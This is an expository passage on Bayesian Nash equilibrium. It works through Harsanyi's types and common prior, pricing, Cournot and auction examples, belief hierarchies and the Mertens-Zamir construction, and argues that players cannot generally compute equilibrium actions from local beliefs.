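# Bayesian Nash equilibrium and why agents cannot in general compute it from local beliefs

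## Games in which players do not know each other's payoffs

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is the standard solution in game theory for games in which players do not know everything about one another. Bidders in a sealed auction, for example, do not know what the object is worth to their rivals, and a firm setting a price rarely knows its competitor's costs. The equilibrium consists of one plan per player, which specifies what the player will do given any private information they might have. No player could do better by switching plans while the others keep theirs. John Harsanyi developed the theory in three papers published in 1967 and 1968. An analyst with a full description of the game can look for such an equilibrium, but a player who knows only their own payoff and has some opinion about the others generally cannot find their part of one.

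### When everyone knows the payoffs

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Nash (1950) defined games this way for any finite number of players in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. Payoffs are numbers that measure how much a player wants an outcome, scaled so that a player who is unsure of the outcome prefers the action with the higher average payoff.

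Take two firms, A and B, that sell the same product. Each must either hold its price or cut it, and they choose at the same moment. Suppose these are their profits, with A's first:

| | B holds | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **A cuts** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold, A should hold, which earns 4 instead of 2. If A expects B to cut, A should cut, which earns 1 instead of 0. If A is unsure and assigns probability *q* to B holding, then holding earns 4*q* on average and cutting earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*, so holding is better whenever *q* is above one third. A best response to a belief about what the others do is an action with the highest expected payoff given that belief.

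A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every player best responds to what the others actually do. This game has two equilibria without randomization, one where both firms hold and one where both cut. In a third, each firm holds with probability one third, which leaves the other indifferent between holding and cutting. *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists* (Gul, 1997) recounts Nash's proof that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium. Some games have an equilibrium only if players can randomize. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, a thief hides an object either inside his car or in the trunk, and a policeman can search only one of the two places. Whatever definite choices they make, one of them would want to change, and in the only equilibrium each chooses either place with probability one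 half.

Even if A knows every payoff in the pricing game, it cannot tell from them alone whether to hold or cut its price, because each choice is part of an equilibrium. But A can at least put itself in B's position and work out what B would want.

### The endless regress of beliefs

Now suppose that each firm knows only its own costs, which may be ordinary, giving the profits above, or low. A low-cost firm earns 5 if it alone cuts its price and 2 if both firms cut. If it holds its price, it earns 4 when its rival also holds and 0 when its rival cuts, as before. It therefore does better by cutting, whatever its rival does. If A knew that B had low costs, A would expect B to cut and would cut as well. But A does not know B's costs, so it cannot fill in B's payoffs in the table.

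Players who do not know each other's payoffs have what Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, called incomplete information. The term covers any game in which some players lack full information about the rules, which include the payoffs, the available strategies and what other players know. Harsanyi warned against confusing it with imperfect information, where players know the rules but have not seen some of the earlier moves, including moves of chance. A card player has imperfect information, for example, because they know the deck and the scoring but not their opponent's hand. By 1967, game theorists had written a great deal about games with imperfect information but had made little progress on games with incomplete information.

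A player might not know what physical result a set of actions will produce, how much another player cares about that result, or which actions the other player can take. Harsanyi reduced all three to uncertainty about payoffs. For the third, he argued that a player who cannot take an action behaves just like one who can, but would get such a low payoff from it that they never take it.

What A should do depends on whether B will hold. An ordinary B will hold only if it thinks A is likely enough to hold, and that depends on what B believes about A's costs, so A needs a belief about B's belief. B's choice also depends on what it thinks A believes about B's costs, so A needs a belief about that too. Harsanyi called A's belief about B's costs a first-order expectation, its belief about B's belief a second-order expectation, and the next a third-order expectation, "and so on ad infinitum". If the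 players express these as probabilities, each level after the first is a probability distribution over the possible distributions one level down. In a game with *n* players, each player needs *n* − 1 first-order expectations and (*n* − 1)² second-order ones.

Harsanyi thought this regress was the basic reason for the lack of progress, because any model built directly on it would be hopelessly cumbersome. He did not claim that the mathematics was impossible. Robert Aumann had already shown how to handle the technical difficulties, and later theorists formally constructed the full hierarchies of beliefs.

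### Harsanyi's device

His way out was to replace the original game with another one that has no regress in its description.

Harsanyi began by combining everything a player privately knows that bears on the game into a single object, the player's type. A type covers the player's own payoffs and its beliefs, which Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, sums up as the player's "tastes and thoughts". In Harsanyi's example of a price war between two firms, a firm's type consisted of its costs and financial resources, together with how much it had found out about its rival. Two firms with identical costs can be different types if one has found out more about its rival.

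Next he imagined that chance draws a type for every player at once, from a single joint probability distribution that all the players know. Economists now call this distribution the common prior. Each player then sees only its own type, and all the players choose their actions. Payoffs depend on both the actions and the types.

In this new game, every player knows the rules, including the possible chance moves and their probabilities, but sees only part of the outcome of those moves. Harsanyi had turned incomplete information into imperfect information, which game theorists already knew how to analyze. He called the result a Bayesian game. A strategy in it is a rule that gives an action, or a probability mix of actions, for each type the player might have, such as "hold if ordinary, cut if low-cost". His sequel, *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, showed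 that each Nash equilibrium of the new game yields a Bayesian equilibrium of the original, and vice versa.

The replacement is faithful only if each type's beliefs in the original game equal those it would get by conditioning the common prior on its own type. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, separated consistent games, where such a prior exists and is essentially unique, from inconsistent ones, where none exists. As Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) report in *Bayesian Games*, he concentrated on consistent games because he thought differences between players' beliefs ought to come from differences in their information, not from different starting points. Economists have disputed this view, and the formal definition does not require a common prior. Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, gives each type its own belief and treats the common prior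 as a further property that a game may have.

Selten suggested a variant that avoids the condition by treating every type as a separate player. The two firms, with two possible cost levels each, become four players. All four choose a price policy, then a lottery picks one version of firm A and one of firm B to do business, and the other two get nothing. Harsanyi noted that one can always build such a game, even from inconsistent beliefs.

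Nobody supposes that the lottery takes place. There was no earlier time when firm A had no costs, and Battigalli calls the opening draw "only a metaphor". Harsanyi listed it as an unrealistic assumption that the method required. A still cannot ignore the lottery, even though it knows its own type. Osborne and Rubinstein explain that B does not know A's type, so B's choice depends on what B thinks each type of A would do. To predict B, A therefore has to ask what it would have done itself with different costs.

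Theorists distinguish three stages in these games. At the ex ante stage, the types have not yet been drawn; at the interim stage, each player knows only its own type; at the ex post stage, everyone knows all the types. Gul illustrates the interim stage with two gamblers who can bet on whether a die rolled in another room will show a high number (4 or more) or a low one. Before the roll, the probability of high is one half. The die lands on 2, but one gambler hears only that the number is even, and the other only that it is prime. The first knows the number is 2, 4 or 6, so he gives high a probability of two thirds, while the second knows it is 2, 3 or 5 and gives high one third. At the ex post stage, both see the die and know that the number is low. The economist William Vickrey had used a similar model to study auctions before Harsanyi wrote. According to Gul, Harsanyi added the argument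 that every case of asymmetric information looks like the interim stage of some such game.

### What a player learns from its own type

A player's interim belief is its belief about the other players' types once it knows its own. The player computes this belief from the common prior using Bayes' rule, dividing the joint probability of its own type and the others' types by the probability of its own type. Knowing its own type gives the player evidence about the others' types if the types are correlated, but not if they are independent.

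Suppose the two firms share some suppliers, so their costs tend to be high or low together. The common prior below uses numbers from an MIT OpenCourseWare exercise.

| | B ordinary | B low-cost |
|---|---|---|
| **A ordinary** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **A low-cost** | 0 | 1/3 |

Before A learns anything, the probability that B is ordinary is 1/3 + 0, or one third. Now A finds that its own costs are ordinary. The top row has a total probability of 2/3, and the part of it in which B is ordinary has 1/3, so

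P(B ordinary | A ordinary) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2.

If A had found that its costs were low, the same calculation would have given 0 / (0 + 1/3) = 0, and A would have been certain that B's costs were low too. So when A learns its own costs, the probability it assigns to B's costs being high changes from 1/3 to 1/2 if A's costs are high, or to 0 if they are low.

The columns give B's beliefs in the same way. An ordinary B is certain that A is ordinary, and a low-cost B thinks it an even chance. A can do this arithmetic too, so an ordinary A assigns probability one half to B being certain that A is ordinary and one half to B giving it even odds. A could go on to work out B's beliefs about A's beliefs, and so on without end. The four numbers in the table determine the beliefs at every level, so no one has to list them separately.

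A's beliefs about B's type do not yet determine what A should do. An ordinary A should hold its price if the chance that B holds is above one third. A low-cost B will certainly cut. If an ordinary B would hold, the chance that B holds is one half, so A should hold. If an ordinary B would cut, the chance is zero, so A should cut. A's interim belief about B's type is the same in both cases. A also needs to know B's strategy, which depends on what B expects A to do.

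### Common knowledge and local beliefs

All of this assumes that both firms have the table and each can count on the other having it. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If two firms each get a private letter about a new tax, both know about the tax, but neither knows that the other knows. If an official instead announces the tax at a meeting where the two sit facing each other, the tax becomes common knowledge between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* traces the first mathematical analysis of the idea to a 1967 report by Friedell and the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*.

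In a Bayesian game the players' types are private, but theorists ordinarily assume that the game itself, meaning the possible types, their payoffs, and their probabilities, is common knowledge. Battigalli points out that this assumption is made informally, outside the mathematics. Harsanyi's device therefore still requires shared knowledge, but of the model that generates the payoffs rather than of the payoffs themselves.

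Many real players have no shared model of the whole game. In this report, a player's "local beliefs" are its knowledge of its own payoff and its beliefs about the others' payoffs or behaviour. They do not include what the others believe. For example, firm A might know its own profit figures and believe that B is as likely as not to have low costs. The table contained both that belief and B's beliefs about A, but without the table, A does not have B's beliefs.

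When players do not know each other's payoffs, three separate questions arise. The first is whether a player's local beliefs determine its equilibrium action, or whether two players with the same local beliefs could have different equilibrium actions. The second is whether a player with the complete model could compute the equilibrium, since the calculation might be too long to finish. The third is whether players who cannot compute the equilibrium could still reach it by playing the game repeatedly and adjusting to what they see.

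## The definition of Bayesian Nash equilibrium, worked through on two games

All three questions depend on what counts as an equilibrium in a Bayesian game. The definition has two standard forms. One treats each player as choosing a complete strategy before learning their type, and the other treats each player as choosing an action after learning it.

### The definition in symbols

A Bayesian game has *n* players. Player *i* has a set of possible actions Aᵢ and a set of possible types Tᵢ. Let t be a list with one type for each player, and t₋ᵢ the same list without player *i*'s type. If the players have types t and take actions a, player *i* gets the payoff uᵢ(a, t). The common prior p(t) is the probability of t, and p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) is the interim belief of type tᵢ. A strategy sᵢ assigns an action sᵢ(tᵢ) to each type tᵢ in Tᵢ.

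Suppose first that players choose their strategies before they learn their types. If s(t) is the list of actions that the strategies produce when the types are t, player *i* expects

Uᵢ(s) = Σ p(t) uᵢ(s(t), t),

where the sum runs over all lists of types. A profile of strategies s* is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every other strategy sᵢ′ that the player could use,

Uᵢ(s*) ≥ Uᵢ(sᵢ′, s*₋ᵢ).

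This is the ordinary Nash condition, applied to a game in which each player picks a whole strategy instead of a single action.

In practice a player knows its type when it acts. A player of type tᵢ that takes action aᵢ expects

Uᵢ(aᵢ, s*₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, s*₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ), t),

where the sum now runs over the other players' types only. In the second form of the definition, s* is an equilibrium if, for every player *i*, every type tᵢ and every action aᵢ,

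Uᵢ(sᵢ*(tᵢ), s*₋ᵢ | tᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(aᵢ, s*₋ᵢ | tᵢ).

Osborne (2018) uses this form in *ECO2030*, describing an equilibrium as a collection of actions, one for each type of each player, in which each action is best for that type given the actions of every type of every other player. If players randomize, sᵢ(tᵢ) is a probability distribution over actions, and the payoffs are averages over these distributions as well.

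In the pricing game from the previous section, suppose both firms hold their price if they are ordinary and cut it if they have low costs. An ordinary A thinks there is an even chance that B is ordinary and will hold. Holding therefore earns A 2 on average and cutting earns 1.5, so A should hold. An ordinary B is certain that A is ordinary and will hold, so B should hold as well. A low-cost firm does better by cutting whatever the other firm does. No type can gain by switching, so the two strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both firms to cut whatever their costs, since no type can gain by switching then either.

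### Why the two forms agree

A player's expected payoff before it learns its type is an average of what its types expect, weighted by how likely each type is:

Uᵢ(s) = Σ p(tᵢ) Uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ | tᵢ).

If no type can gain by changing its action, no change of strategy can raise this average, so the second form implies the first. Conversely, suppose one type tᵢ could gain g by switching to another action. Changing the strategy for that type alone would raise the player's average payoff by p(tᵢ) × g. This is more than zero if the type has positive probability, so the original strategy was not the best one to choose in advance. A strategy that is best in advance must therefore be best for every type with positive probability.

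In the pricing game, before A learns its costs, the equilibrium above gives it an expected payoff of 4/3 + 0 + 2/3 = 2, with one term for each of the three possible pairs of types. If A's ordinary type also cut, A's expected payoff would be 2/3 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 5/3. The difference of 1/3 is the ordinary type's loss of 1/2 multiplied by that type's probability of 2/3.

If a type has probability zero, its action does not affect the average, so the first form allows it to do anything, while the second still requires it to choose a best response. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 1*) calls the first form more permissive for this reason, but the two can differ only on a set of types with total probability zero. Harsanyi stated the same result as the first theorem of his theory.

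The choice between the two descriptions can matter a great deal when players bargain over a joint plan, as Harsanyi showed with a two-person cooperative game in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*. Players who choose strategies in advance can commit themselves before they learn their types, which real players usually cannot do. Harsanyi preferred a representation that keeps the complete strategies but measures payoffs separately for each type. Either description works for Nash equilibrium, because each player takes the others' strategies as fixed.

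Both forms fit games in which all players move once, at the same time. In games with several moves, a player may learn about the others' types from their moves. *An Introduction to Applicable Game Theory* (Gibbons, 1997) explains that economists then use a stronger concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, to exclude implausible equilibria.

### Why an equilibrium exists

Every Bayesian game with finitely many players, types and actions has at least one Bayesian Nash equilibrium if players can randomize. The proof treats each type as a separate player, as Selten did. Type tᵢ chooses from the actions in Aᵢ, and its payoff is the type-by-type expected payoff defined above. This gives an ordinary game with finitely many players and actions, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. In that equilibrium every type best responds to the actions of all the other players' types, which is the second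 form of the definition. *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* credits Harsanyi with this reduction, which his concept of types made possible.

Nash's theorem rests on a fixed-point argument. The argument maps each list of mixed actions, one for each player, to all the lists that consist of best responses to it. An equilibrium is a list that is among its own best responses. In a finite game every player always has a best response, and any mix of two best responses is also a best response. If an action stays optimal as the other players' mixed actions approach a limit, it is also optimal at that limit. Wolitzky shows that these properties are enough to apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists. The argument gives no practical way to find one, and doing so can be very hard even for someone who has the full model.

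The proof needs only a belief for each type, not a common prior. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) extends the existence result to a wide class of games under a condition on the players' beliefs. Roughly, there must be a single distribution, under which types are independent, that gives positive probability to every event to which any player gives positive probability. Games with finitely many types always meet this condition.

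Without a common prior, though, an equilibrium can involve behavior that a common prior would rule out. Peters's *Bayesian Equilibrium* illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. When everything is common knowledge, the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random with equal chances. Suppose instead that each player has a "heads" type and a "tails" type that differ only in their beliefs. Player 1's heads type is certain that it faces player 2's heads type, so it shows heads. Player 2's heads type is certain that it faces player 1's tails type, so it also shows heads, to avoid a match. The tails types have the opposite beliefs and show tails. Every type best responds to what it believes the other player will do, and is right about what each of the other player's types does,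 so this is an equilibrium. If both players are heads types, they both show heads, and player 2 loses because it is wrong about which type it faces. The definition requires players to be right about each other's strategies, but whether they are right about types depends on where their beliefs came from.

Existence is less straightforward when there are infinitely many types. *Existence of Equilibrium in Bayesian Games with Infinitely Many Players* recounts that Milgrom and Weber, and later Balder, proved existence results for such games within Harsanyi's framework. In many economic examples, it is easier to derive an equilibrium directly.

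### Two firms choosing quantities

In Cournot's model of competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. Osborne sets out a version in which one firm's cost is private. Suppose the price is 12 minus the combined output of two firms. Firm 1 produces at no cost, and both firms know this. Firm 2's cost per unit is either 0 or 3, with equal probability. Firm 2 knows its cost, but firm 1 knows only the probabilities.

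Firm 1 has one type, so its strategy is a single quantity, q₁. Firm 2's strategy consists of two quantities, q₂(0) and q₂(3). If firm 2 has cost c, its profit is

q₂ (12 − q₁ − q₂ − c).

As firm 2 produces more, this profit first rises and then falls. It peaks where its slope, 12 − c − q₁ − 2q₂, is zero, which gives one best response for each type:

q₂(0) = 6 − q₁/2,

q₂(3) = 4.5 − q₁/2.

Firm 1 does not know which of these quantities it will face, so it maximizes the average of its profits in the two cases:

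½ q₁ (12 − q₁ − q₂(0)) + ½ q₁ (12 − q₁ − q₂(3)).

This equals q₁ (12 − q₁ − m), where m is the average of firm 2's two quantities. Firm 1's best response is therefore q₁ = 6 − m/2.

From firm 2's two equations, m = 5.25 − q₁/2. Substituting this into firm 1's best response gives

q₁ = 6 − ½ (5.25 − q₁/2) = 3.375 + q₁/4,

so three quarters of q₁ is 3.375, and q₁ = 4.5. Firm 2 then produces q₂(0) = 3.75 if its cost is 0 and q₂(3) = 2.25 if its cost is 3. The average is 3, and 6 − 3/2 is indeed 4.5.

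These formulas hold as long as the price stays above zero, and here it is at least 3.75. *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in 'Linear' Cournot Models with Private Information about Costs* (2014) shows that such games can have several equilibria for some demand and cost figures, because the price falls linearly only until it reaches zero.

### What changes when a cost is private

If both firms knew firm 2's cost c, they would play a separate game for each value of c. Firm 1 would choose q₁ = 6 − q₂/2 and firm 2 would choose q₂ = 6 − c/2 − q₁/2. Solving these gives q₁ = 4 + c/3 and q₂ = 4 − 2c/3. Each firm would produce 4 if c were 0, while firm 1 would produce 5 and firm 2 would produce 2 if c were 3.

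| Firm 2's cost | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, private | 4.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 16.88 | 14.06 |
| 0, known to both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 3, private | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5.25 | 23.63 | 5.06 |
| 3, known to both | 5 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 4 |

If both firms know firm 2's cost, each firm's equilibrium strategy is a single quantity, but if the cost is private, firm 2's strategy is a function from its cost to a quantity. Firm 2 produces only the quantity for its actual cost, but firm 1's choice depends on the quantities for both possible costs.

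Firm 1's output of 4.5 is a best response to an even chance that firm 2 produces 3.75 or 2.25, but not to either quantity alone. Only the average of firm 2's output matters in this game, because the price falls linearly as output rises. In most games, a player would need the whole distribution of its rival's actions to find a best response.

Both of firm 2's possible costs affect the outcome, even though it has only one of them. Suppose its cost is 0. Firm 2 knows this and knows that firm 1 has no private information, yet it produces 3.75 instead of 4 because firm 1 has to allow for a cost of 3 and so produces more. If the alternative cost were 6 instead of 3, the same calculation would give q₁ = 5 and q₂(0) = 3.5. Firm 2 would then produce another quarter of a unit less, even though its own cost would still be 0.

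A set of 2025 course notes on Bayesian games has a more extreme example. Two players each choose a joint action or a safe one. They get 2 each if both choose the joint action, 1 each if both choose the safe one, and nothing if they choose differently. There are three possible states, with probabilities 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13. The payoffs are the same in every state, except that in the first state player 1 gets 3 instead of nothing for playing safe when player 2 plays joint. Player 1 learns only whether the state is the first one, and player 2 learns only whether it is the third.

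In the third state both players know the payoffs, and both would like to choose the joint action together. They still play safe:

- In the first state, player 1 plays safe because it pays more whatever player 2 does.
- If player 2 cannot rule out the first state, it gives that state a probability of 3/4. The joint action then pays at most 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 on average and the safe action at least 3/4, so player 2 plays safe.
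- If player 1 knows that the state is not the first, it gives the second state a probability of 3/4. Player 2 will play safe there, so player 1 should play safe too, by the same arithmetic.
- In the third state, player 2 knows the state, but it also knows that player 1 will play safe. It therefore plays safe as well.

In the third state, both players know that the first has not occurred. The first state still affects their play, because player 1 cannot rule out that player 2 considers it possible.

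Secrecy about its cost hurts firm 2 when that cost is 0, lowering its profit from 16 to 14.06, and helps it when the cost is 3, raising its profit from 4 to 5.06. Averaged over the two costs, secrecy lowers firm 2's profit from 10 to 9.56 and firm 1's from 20.5 to 20.25. This result depends on the form of competition. In *Bertrand competition with one sided cost uncertainty* (2026), where firms compete by setting prices, an entrant can gain by limiting its investment in cheaper production so that the incumbent stays unsure of its costs, because this uncertainty softens the competition.

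A player can also earn less by learning more when others know that it has done so. In another example from the 2025 course notes, neither player knows which of two equally likely states holds, and in the unique equilibrium each earns 4. If player 2 learns the state, it has a dominant action in each one, meaning one that is best whatever player 1 does. Player 1 expects this and switches its action to protect itself. Player 1 then earns 1 and player 2 earns 3. A person deciding alone could ignore unwanted information, but here player 1 would not believe that player 2 was ignoring it.

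Finally, a player can follow its equilibrium strategy and regret the result. If firm 2's cost turns out to be 0, firm 2 produces 3.75, and firm 1 would have earned more by producing 4.125. If the cost turns out to be 3, firm 1 would have earned more by producing 4.875. Either way, firm 1's profit is about 0.14 lower than it could have been. In a Nash equilibrium without private information or randomization, no player would want to change its action after seeing what the others did.

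An ex post Nash equilibrium avoids this regret. Brown University's 2025 notes *Bayesian Games* define it as one in which every player's action is a best response for every possible list of types, so players would not change their actions even if they learned all the types. Not every game has such an equilibrium. The quantity game has none, because firm 1 would have to produce 4 in one case and 5 in the other, and it cannot tell the cases apart.

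### Bidding in a first-price auction

In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. Suppose *n* bidders each have a private value for the object, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A bidder with value *v* who wins with a bid of *b* gains *v* − *b*, and the others gain nothing.

A bidder's type is its value, and its strategy is a rule b(v) that gives a bid for each value. A bidder who bids its full value never makes a profit. Bidding less increases the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning.

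The existence proof above does not cover this game, which has infinitely many values and bids. Wolitzky points out that some of the more general existence theorems don't cover auctions either, because payoffs can jump when a slightly higher bid turns a loss into a win. But this game is simple enough to solve directly.

Peters begins by guessing that all the bidders use the same rule and that it gives higher bids for higher values. Consider a bidder with value v who bids as if its value were x, and so bids b(x). It beats any one rival if that rival's value is below x, which has probability x. It beats all n − 1 rivals with probability xⁿ⁻¹, so its expected gain is

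(v − b(x)) xⁿ⁻¹.

If b is an equilibrium rule, the bidder can do no better than to bid according to its true value, so this expression must be largest at x = v. Its slope there must be zero:

(n − 1) vⁿ⁻² (v − b(v)) − b′(v) vⁿ⁻¹ = 0.

The terms containing b are together the derivative of b(v) vⁿ⁻¹, so the equation can be rewritten as

d/dv [b(v) vⁿ⁻¹] = (n − 1) vⁿ⁻¹.

Integrating both sides from 0 to v gives b(v) vⁿ⁻¹ = ((n − 1)/n) vⁿ, and therefore

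b(v) = ((n − 1)/n) v.

With two bidders each bids half its value, and with ten each bids nine tenths.

The rule still needs checking, because a slope of zero does not prove that the bidder has found its best bid. If everyone else follows the rule, the slope of the expected gain is (n − 1) xⁿ⁻² (v − x). This is positive when x is below v and negative when x is above it, so the gain is largest at x = v. A bidder could also bid more than (n − 1)/n, the highest bid under the rule, but it would pay more without improving its chance of winning. No bidder can therefore gain by departing from the rule, and the initial guess that bids rise with values was correct.

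Under this formula, each bidder bids what it expects its strongest rival's value to be, assuming that it wins. If a bidder with value v wins, all its rivals have values below v, and the highest of those values is on average (n − 1)/n of v. With more bidders, the highest rival value is likely to be closer to v, so the bidder bids closer to v.

Regret is possible here too. Suppose one of two bidders has a value of 0.8 and so bids 0.4. If the other has a value of 0.2 and bids 0.1, the first wins but could have paid far less. If the other has a value of 0.9 and bids 0.45, the first loses an object it could have won at a profit. Sellers can remove this regret by charging the winner the second-highest bid. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* show that it is then an equilibrium for all bidders to bid their full values, since no bidder can do better whatever the others bid.

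### Why the rules must be solved together

In both games, calculating each player's strategy requires the other's. Firm 1 needs the average of firm 2's two quantities before it can choose its own, and firm 2 needs firm 1's quantity before it can choose either of its two. Substituting one firm's equations into the other's left a single equation with q₁ on both sides, which gave the solution.

Suppose firm 1 skips this step and assumes that firm 2 will produce 4 on average. Its best response is to produce 4. But if firm 2 expected firm 1 to produce 4, it would produce 4 if its cost were 0 and 2.5 if its cost were 3, which is 3.25 on average. Firm 1's output would therefore be a best response to a wrong belief. To correct that belief, firm 1 would have to work out firm 2's strategy, which depends in turn on what firm 2 expects from firm 1.

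In the auction, the common rule b determines the chance of winning, which each bidder needs to know before it can choose a bid. With two bidders and uniformly distributed values, if the rival bids a fixed fraction of its value, the bidder doesn't need to know the fraction as long as it is at least one half, because the best response is always to bid half of one's own value. But if the rival bids the square of its value, a bid of x wins with probability √x, and the expected gain (v − x)√x is largest at x = v/3. The bidder should now bid a third of its value, although its beliefs about the rival's value are the same as before. These two rules are not an equilibrium either, because against someone who bids a third of their value, the rival would do best to bid half of its own, up to a maximum of 1/3, which is enough to win for certain.

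Osborne gives an example in which the whole rule comes down to one number. Several people decide separately whether to pay for something that all of them will enjoy if at least one of them pays. The benefit is worth 1 to each person, and each knows only their own cost of contributing. A person should contribute if their cost is below the probability that nobody else will. If everyone contributes when their cost is below some cutoff c, and G(c) is the probability that a person's cost is below c, then the equilibrium cutoff must satisfy

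c = (1 − G(c))ⁿ⁻¹.

Each person's best cutoff depends on the cutoff the others use, so c appears on both sides of the equation. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium cutoff is 0.5 for two people and about 0.38 for three. Someone with a cost of 0.45 should therefore contribute in a group of two but not in a group of three, provided the others use the equilibrium cutoff.

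## What a player must know to find its part of the equilibrium

A firm in the quantity game would have to solve for both firms' strategies to work out its own output by reasoning alone. It would need to know each firm's possible types, what each type earns and what each type believes about the other firm. If the game had several equilibria, it would also need to know which one its rival was following.

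### Types, payoffs and beliefs

A player needs the whole list of types, including some that it knows nobody has. In the game from the 2025 course notes, each player chooses between a joint action and a safe one. In the third state, player 2 knows that the first state has not occurred. If it ignored the first state, it would choose the joint action. Player 1 would still play safe, so player 2 would get a payoff of 0 instead of 1.

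A player must also know the payoffs of every type. Suppose an ordinary firm A in the pricing game thinks B has low costs with probability three quarters. A low-cost firm always cuts, so B holds with probability at most one quarter, and A should cut. But if a low-cost firm earned only 3, instead of 5, from cutting while its rival holds, it would prefer to hold when its rival does, and both firms holding whatever their costs would be an equilibrium. A cannot rule this equilibrium out unless it knows the low-cost firm's profits. A must also know its own profits at both cost levels, because B does not know A's costs.

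Finally, A needs to know what each type of B believes. Under the earlier common prior, ordinary firms can both hold in equilibrium. Now suppose an ordinary B is no longer certain that A is ordinary and thinks the chance is only one in four. A low-cost A always cuts, so B expects A to hold with probability at most one quarter, and B cuts. A should therefore cut too, even though its payoffs and its belief about B's costs are unchanged.

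### Choosing among several equilibria

Even a player who knows all of this may be unable to find its part of the equilibrium. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) uses a game in which two players, Rowena and Colin, each choose C or D. They get 2 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and nothing if they choose differently. Everyone knows the payoffs, and there are no private types.

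As in the pricing game with known costs, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose C and also for both to choose D, and Rowena cannot tell from the payoffs which to expect. Even though both do better if they both choose C, she cannot be sure Colin will choose it, because he has a reason to do so only if he expects her to. If he expects her to choose D, his best choice is D.

The pricing game with private costs has the same problem. If an ordinary firm A follows the equilibrium in which ordinary firms hold, while firm B follows the one in which every firm cuts, A earns 0 when it could have earned 1. This can happen even when both firms have the complete model and solve it without error.

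The definition of equilibrium avoids this difficulty by assuming that players are right about each other's strategies. Battigalli describes traditional equilibrium analysis as assuming that each player can somehow "divinate" the others' decision rules.

### Belief hierarchies, order by order

A common prior supplies every type's beliefs at once. Without one, a player has to build up the others' beliefs level by level.

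Let X₀ be the set of physical facts that the players are unsure of, such as the two firms' costs, and let Δ(X) be the set of probability distributions over a set X. A first-order belief is a member of Δ(X₀). A second-order belief covers both the facts and the other player's first-order belief, so it is a distribution over X₁ = X₀ × Δ(X₀). A third-order belief is a distribution over X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁), and so on without end. A player's belief hierarchy is the whole sequence of these beliefs.

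The earlier table gives an ordinary A's first two orders of belief in the pricing game. At the third order, A believes that an ordinary B is certain that A gives B even odds of being ordinary. A also believes that a low-cost B thinks A is equally likely to give those odds or to be certain that B has low costs.

A sequence of distributions must meet two conditions to make sense as a player's beliefs. Its levels must agree, so A's second-order belief must give a total probability of one half to the cases where B is ordinary, as its first-order belief does. The player must also know its own beliefs. Theorists call a hierarchy that meets both conditions coherent.

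### What Mertens and Zamir proved

Harsanyi had replaced the hierarchies with types, but it was not obvious that types could express every hierarchy a player might have. The definition looks circular because a type includes a belief about the other players' types, which themselves include beliefs about types. Dekel and Gul explain in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* how Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir resolved this in 1985, after related constructions by other mathematicians.

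A standard theorem of Kolmogorov's implies that if A's hierarchy is coherent, its infinitely many levels together determine one probability distribution over the physical facts and B's entire hierarchy. But A might give some probability to B's hierarchy being incoherent, in which case A could not work out what B believes about A's hierarchy. The construction therefore keeps only hierarchies for which coherence is common knowledge. Each hierarchy in the remaining set T corresponds to a distribution over the physical facts and the other player's hierarchies in T, so the hierarchies can themselves serve as types.

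A single space of types can therefore hold every coherent hierarchy, so economists lose no generality by using Harsanyi's types. They can also treat the space as common knowledge without adding assumptions about the players' beliefs, because each type already specifies a player's beliefs at every level. Aumann and Brandenburger note that even the system of types that represents a single hierarchy is often uncountably infinite.

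The theorem starts from players who already have complete hierarchies, and it doesn't show how a player could find out anyone else's. Firm A could understand the whole space and still not know which point in it describes B. Partial information would not be enough either. In an example from Dekel and Gul, player 1 knows a fact that player 2 does not. This description fits one model in which player 1 knows that player 2 is uninformed and another in which player 1 does not know it, so someone who has only the description cannot choose between them.

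The construction gives each type a belief about the other types, but it does not produce a prior, a single distribution from which all these beliefs could have come.

### The common prior and the agreement theorem

Robert Aumann took up Harsanyi's argument for the common prior, that people's beliefs should differ only if their information does.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and the probabilities they now give to some event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities are equal.

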